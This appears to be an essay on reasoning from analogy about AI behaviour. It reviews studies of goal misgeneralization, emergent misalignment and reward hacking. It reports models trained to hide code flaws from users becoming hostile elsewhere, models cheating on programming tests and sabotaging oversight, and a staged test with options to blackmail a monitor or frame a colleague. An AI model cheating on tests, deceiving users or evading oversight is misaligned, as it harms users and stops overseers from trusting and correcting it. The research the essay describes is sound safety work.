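Human forgetting is a weaker basis for predicting that Claude will forget the beginning of a conversation. People's short-term memory fades within seconds, but a language model can look back at any earlier word in the text it is processing. This difference is critical because the human limit depends on not having such a record. Looking back does not remove the limit on how much Claude can represent at one moment, and its mental arithmetic did get somewhat worse when it had to keep another concept in mind.

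### Learning to play a person

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed that AI assistants may behave like people because they play a human-like character. Learning to predict human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, rewarding a model for one action may also change its behaviour in other situations, because the training favours the kind of character who would take that action.

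An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 fits this idea well. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not disclose them. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for it to teach a class. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but showing students a mistake doesn't suggest that a teacher is untrustworthy.

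Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if somebody interrupted its work, but didn't train it to behave differently in the work itself. On a test of whether it admitted that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ethical-word activity that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22. Many people can recite a principle without following it, so a forecast based on human hypocrisy would have underestimated how much this training changed the model's behavior.

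Human writing contains every sort of character. Before its later training, the model that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a workspace but no settled point of view. It acquired an assistant's perspective only afterwards. Knowing that a model learned from people is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be kind or cruel. A forecaster would also need to know which character the training selected, and whether that character persists under pressure or when a user asks for another role.

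Models can also learn some human traits from writing better than others. Writing contains people's manners, arguments and excuses in detail, but only descriptions of their hunger and tiredness. A model may learn to write that it is tired after a long task, but it has no muscles to rest and lacks the inborn rewards that shape a child's learning, so that statement is a poor reason to expect it to make a tired person's mistakes.

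### Is it safer to refuse all comparison?

Because people so easily see minds where there are none, some prefer to avoid comparing AI systems to humans at all. The primatologist Frans de Waal called a similar attitude toward animals "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. Demanding strong evidence for every similarity while accepting every difference without evidence is a bias. Someone who says Claude is "only a program" has pointed out a difference between Claude and a person, but hasn't explained why that difference would stop Claude from, say, planning ahead.

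Summerfield and colleagues recommend preferring a simpler explanation to one that involves beliefs and desires. This is sensible when both explanations fit the evidence, as when models fail a test because somebody told them to, but it is no reason to avoid an experiment that could show which explanation is right. Anyone who compares AI systems to golden retrievers instead of chimpanzees still needs to say what the predicted behaviour depends on.

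Comparisons with people can also suggest new experiments. Dehaene and colleagues pointed out that people can learn to connect two overlapping signals without being aware of the connection, but usually need to be aware of it if there is a gap of a second or two between the signals. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, designed a similar test for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, every sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the workspace made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

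## When should an analogy give way to direct evidence?

An argument from analogy makes up for a lack of evidence about its target, so it may add nothing once people have observed the target. Research on human awareness gave Lindsey the idea for his test of Claude, but only the test could show what Claude does. His results are better evidence of how well Claude connects "violin" with "river" than people's performance on a similar task.

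*The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with wars. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so the next war to break out will probably have fewer than a million too. That is a reasonable first estimate, and a forecaster could improve it by choosing a more suitable set of past wars. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine in this way, because people have evidence about that war in particular. For a conclusion Q, the analogy adds nothing if

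P(Q | direct evidence, analogy) = P(Q | direct evidence)

where the upright bar means "given". Someone who already has the direct evidence should then keep the same estimate after hearing the analogy.

The two sides can differ when the direct evidence is poor. Suppose one war in ten has more than a million casualties, and someone who counts the casualties of a particular war reports more than a million. The table gives the probability that the report is right, first for someone who starts from the record of other wars and then for someone who ignores it and starts from even odds.

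| How often such counts are right | Starting from the record (10%) | Starting from even odds (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 70% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |

With a very reliable count, the record of other wars hardly matters. With a poor one, it matters a great deal.

An analogy can also help people interpret direct evidence. Governments at war have often understated their own losses, so someone who knows about earlier wars will be more suspicious of an official casualty figure. Evidence is direct only for the case it was collected from. The casualties of a war's first month can help predict the total for the whole war only if the later months resemble the first.

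*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that in 2005 a very broad analogy could reasonably have been part of a best guess about AI. It argues that people can now watch how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, and that even poor evidence of this sort is better than a comparison with evolution. In 2015, its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots later held intelligent conversations with little sign of any goals.

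### A coin at the end of the level

Some of the earliest direct evidence about what training instils came from a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level would have earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still dodged enemies skilfully, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end.

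Raw scores can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%, since a player who keeps running right will often bump into the coin. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it wanted the coin. It also ran straight past coins that it could have collected.

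*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports a remedy. When researchers scattered the coins over the last fifth of each level during training, the program went for the coin wherever it was. Nobody can rerun human evolution with ice cream available, but anyone with a computer can move the coin and train the program again. Given these experiments, the evolution argument adds little support for the modest claim that training can produce the wrong goal.

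A program that plays one simple game is very different from a language model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether models pursue reward for its own sake. They used the coin only as a famous example of right answers produced for the wrong reasons.

### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment", and have since run many experiments looking for it in other models and with other kinds of bad examples.

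In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the model Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers until researchers trained it on risky financial advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a much smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, gave good answers more than 95% of the time until researchers trained versions of it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial or sports advice each answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times.

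| Model | Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Finance | 40.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Cars, careers or education | Over 40% |
| Models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Medicine | 26.8% |
| | Finance | 34.5% |
| | Sports | 27.3% |

The studies used different questions, so the figures don't show which kind of advice does the most harm. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that training on insecure code made all four of its models less aligned, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o.

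However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read a set of bad examples, before training it on them. They also measured how far its activity on each of 822 test questions was from the average for those examples. After the training, another model graded its answers to the questions for "evilness". The further a question had been from the training examples, the less evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation was −0.73, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect negative one.

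Li and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that bad training gives a model an evil character. When they simply instructed four models to be evil, distance made almost no difference on average (a correlation of −0.08). But individual results ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model the instruction produced much the same pattern as the training. People with bad characters also behave worse in some settings than in others. So the finding counts against a uniformly evil character, but not against every comparison with human character.

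Another of their results is harder to reconcile with any such comparison. Misaligned answers fell by about half when they presented the same content as computer code instead of advice or ordinary chat. It is unclear why a person who gave dangerous medical advice would be less corrupted by writing it as a program.

### Learning to cheat

Researchers supplied the bad examples in those experiments, but models can also learn bad behaviour without them through reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a reward instead of doing the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. Its score on a measure of sabotaging human oversight rose, while a baseline model's fell.

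Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave 103 programming problems with incorrect tests to Llama-3.3-70B, so that the model could earn more by cheating than by solving the problem. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured how the model behaved in other staged situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. They combined ten measures into a score from 0 to 1.

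| Training | What the model learned | Misalignment in separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests | To cheat | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Flawed tests, after documents in favour of reward hacking | To cheat | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise in misalignment. The rise also largely disappeared when the model was told in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, although it still cheated.

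That suggests a comparison with people, since someone who thinks a trick is allowed has no reason to feel like a cheat for using it. If the comparison held, persuading the model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable should also work. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The model's statements about cheating were direct evidence, but they poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

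Direct evidence can also conflict, and a reader who knew only one of the following studies would be too confident. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its own programming tasks became broadly and consistently misaligned. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Jose and Stastny report that those models reliably learned to cheat, but that misalignment appeared in only some models and runs. They add that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from telling the models that cheating was acceptable.

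Good behaviour can also generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements well beyond the subjects used in training. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Jose and Stastny report that the effects of training models on documents about AI alignment often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

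### Today's models as a source

All of this is direct evidence about the models researchers tested. Applying it to a far more capable system that nobody has built is another argument from analogy, with today's models as the source. These models are a better source than human evolution if developers build the later system in a similar way, because gradient descent will then adjust the system's weights directly, and the system will learn from human writing. But some differences between today's models and the later system could be critical, and which ones depends on the result people want to apply.

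| Result in today's systems | What it depends on | Difference that could be critical |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin during training corrected the goal | Researchers could stage the new situation | Only the later system could create some of the situations it will face |
| Permission to cheat limited the harm in one study | Researchers knew how the model was cheating | The later system may cheat in ways nobody notices |
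| Bad answers became rarer further from the training examples | How the model represents different subjects | The later system may connect subjects more closely |

None of these differences would stop a more capable system from learning the wrong goal, so that warning applies to such a system more easily than the remedies do. How often it would happen is harder to infer, because the rates already vary between models of the same generation.

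Researchers can test this kind of inference by using results from one generation of models to predict the results for the next before they examine it. If several of these predictions succeed, people have some reason to trust the next prediction. Success across small steps would give them much less reason to trust a prediction across a large jump in ability of the kind Soares expects.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

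In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that people who worry about AI choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. For example, they compare an AI system to a chimpanzee, which may attack the people who raised it, rather than to a golden retriever. They also compare AI to human evolution rather than to what a person learns in a lifetime. Barnett doesn't object to analogies that explain an idea, and he accepts that the chimpanzee example shows that a friendly appearance might deceive. But he thinks people who use analogies as arguments should look for every relevant case, and preferably replace the analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself.

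David Manheim replied that Barnett had no better alternative to analogies. A tested theory of how AI systems think would be preferable, but nobody had one even for the models of the time, let alone future systems. Barnett had offered his own picture of the future, in which people shape AI systems to fit into society, as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", though he had also said that the picture was not an argument. Manheim thought there was a hidden comparison in the word "straightforward", because a straightforward extrapolation requires assuming that change will continue in a straight line and not speed up or jump.

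A small example supports him. If a system scores 10, 20 and 40 in successive years, a forecaster might add another 20 and predict 60, or double the score and predict 80. Both forecasts rely on next year being similar to earlier years, but they differ in what stays the same. Some comparisons are still better than others. This year's model is a much better source than a chimpanzee for predictions about next year's model, and Manheim agreed that analogies are less useful than a working theory for discussing current models.

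Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested pairing an analogy with a rival and explaining which is closer. This works well for Barnett's two animals. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, whereas someone who raises a chimpanzee changes its experiences but not its inherited drives. Comparing the two raises the question of whether training changes what an AI system is disposed to do or only how it usually appears. Researchers can investigate that without either animal. Jose and Stastny's documents changed what a model said but didn't prevent the misalignment that followed, while the gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported persisted despite attempts to undermine them. Training can evidently do either, so neither animal is a reliable analogy for all training.

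### The claim that AI is different

Some people argue instead that AI is too different from anything in the past for precedents to apply. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, considers this the main premise behind many arguments that AI threatens human survival. When sceptics point out that rulers have controlled populations by force for thousands of years, defenders of the premise reply that a superintelligent system would be more capable and less human. They also say it would find a way round any practical obstacles to rapid progress that sceptics mention. AgentMa complains that no observation could count against a premise used this way, because its defenders can always imagine a system different enough that the comparison fails.

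A real difference between two cases may be irrelevant, and a difference may matter even if nobody has observed it yet. Anyone who says that AI is different from people whom rulers controlled by force has to name what that control depended on and give a reason to think it will be missing. Those rulers relied on their captives' fear of pain, their need for food and the difficulty of plotting in secret. An AI system might lack the first two, and researchers can use existing systems to study whether it could plot in secret. Calling AI "more capable" is too vague unless somebody specifies what the system could do that the captives could not. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, since enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their rulers.

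Vivek S gives a better example in a reply to AgentMa. He thinks that earlier technologies are a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but not to whether AI will take over all the mental work that people do. Electricity and television never took over that work, but there was no clear way they could have, whereas a system that can reason and write might. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI may not be the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

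The claim that *no* precedent applies is much bolder. It would need a critical difference between AI and every possible precedent, and people who make it would also have to give up comparisons with evolution, chimpanzees and anything else that supports their own forecast. In a comment on the original version of *But AI is Different*, Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, argues that sceptics need evidence that AI is relevantly like earlier technologies as much as others need evidence that it is different.

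AgentMa also argues that philosophical predictions have a poor record, citing an example from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Russian revolutionaries argued intensely about their country's future but overlooked what people now think matters most for economic growth, such as free exchange and scattered knowledge. This is itself an argument from analogy, and it rests on one chosen case, with no count of successful predictions. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, so people can hardly expect to predict something unprecedented. But explaining an event and predicting one are different tasks. A doctor may correctly warn a heavy smoker with high blood pressure that he is at risk of a heart attack, yet be unable to say afterwards whether smoking or blood pressure caused it.

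AgentMa does identify a habit worth checking for. Someone who cites emergent misalignment as a warning about future systems, but dismisses Jagadeesh and colleagues' reassuring results because future systems will be different, needs to explain why that difference doesn't also weaken the warning. One possible reason is that a safe system has to behave well even in situations that no test included, but anyone estimating how likely harm is should still count the reassuring results.
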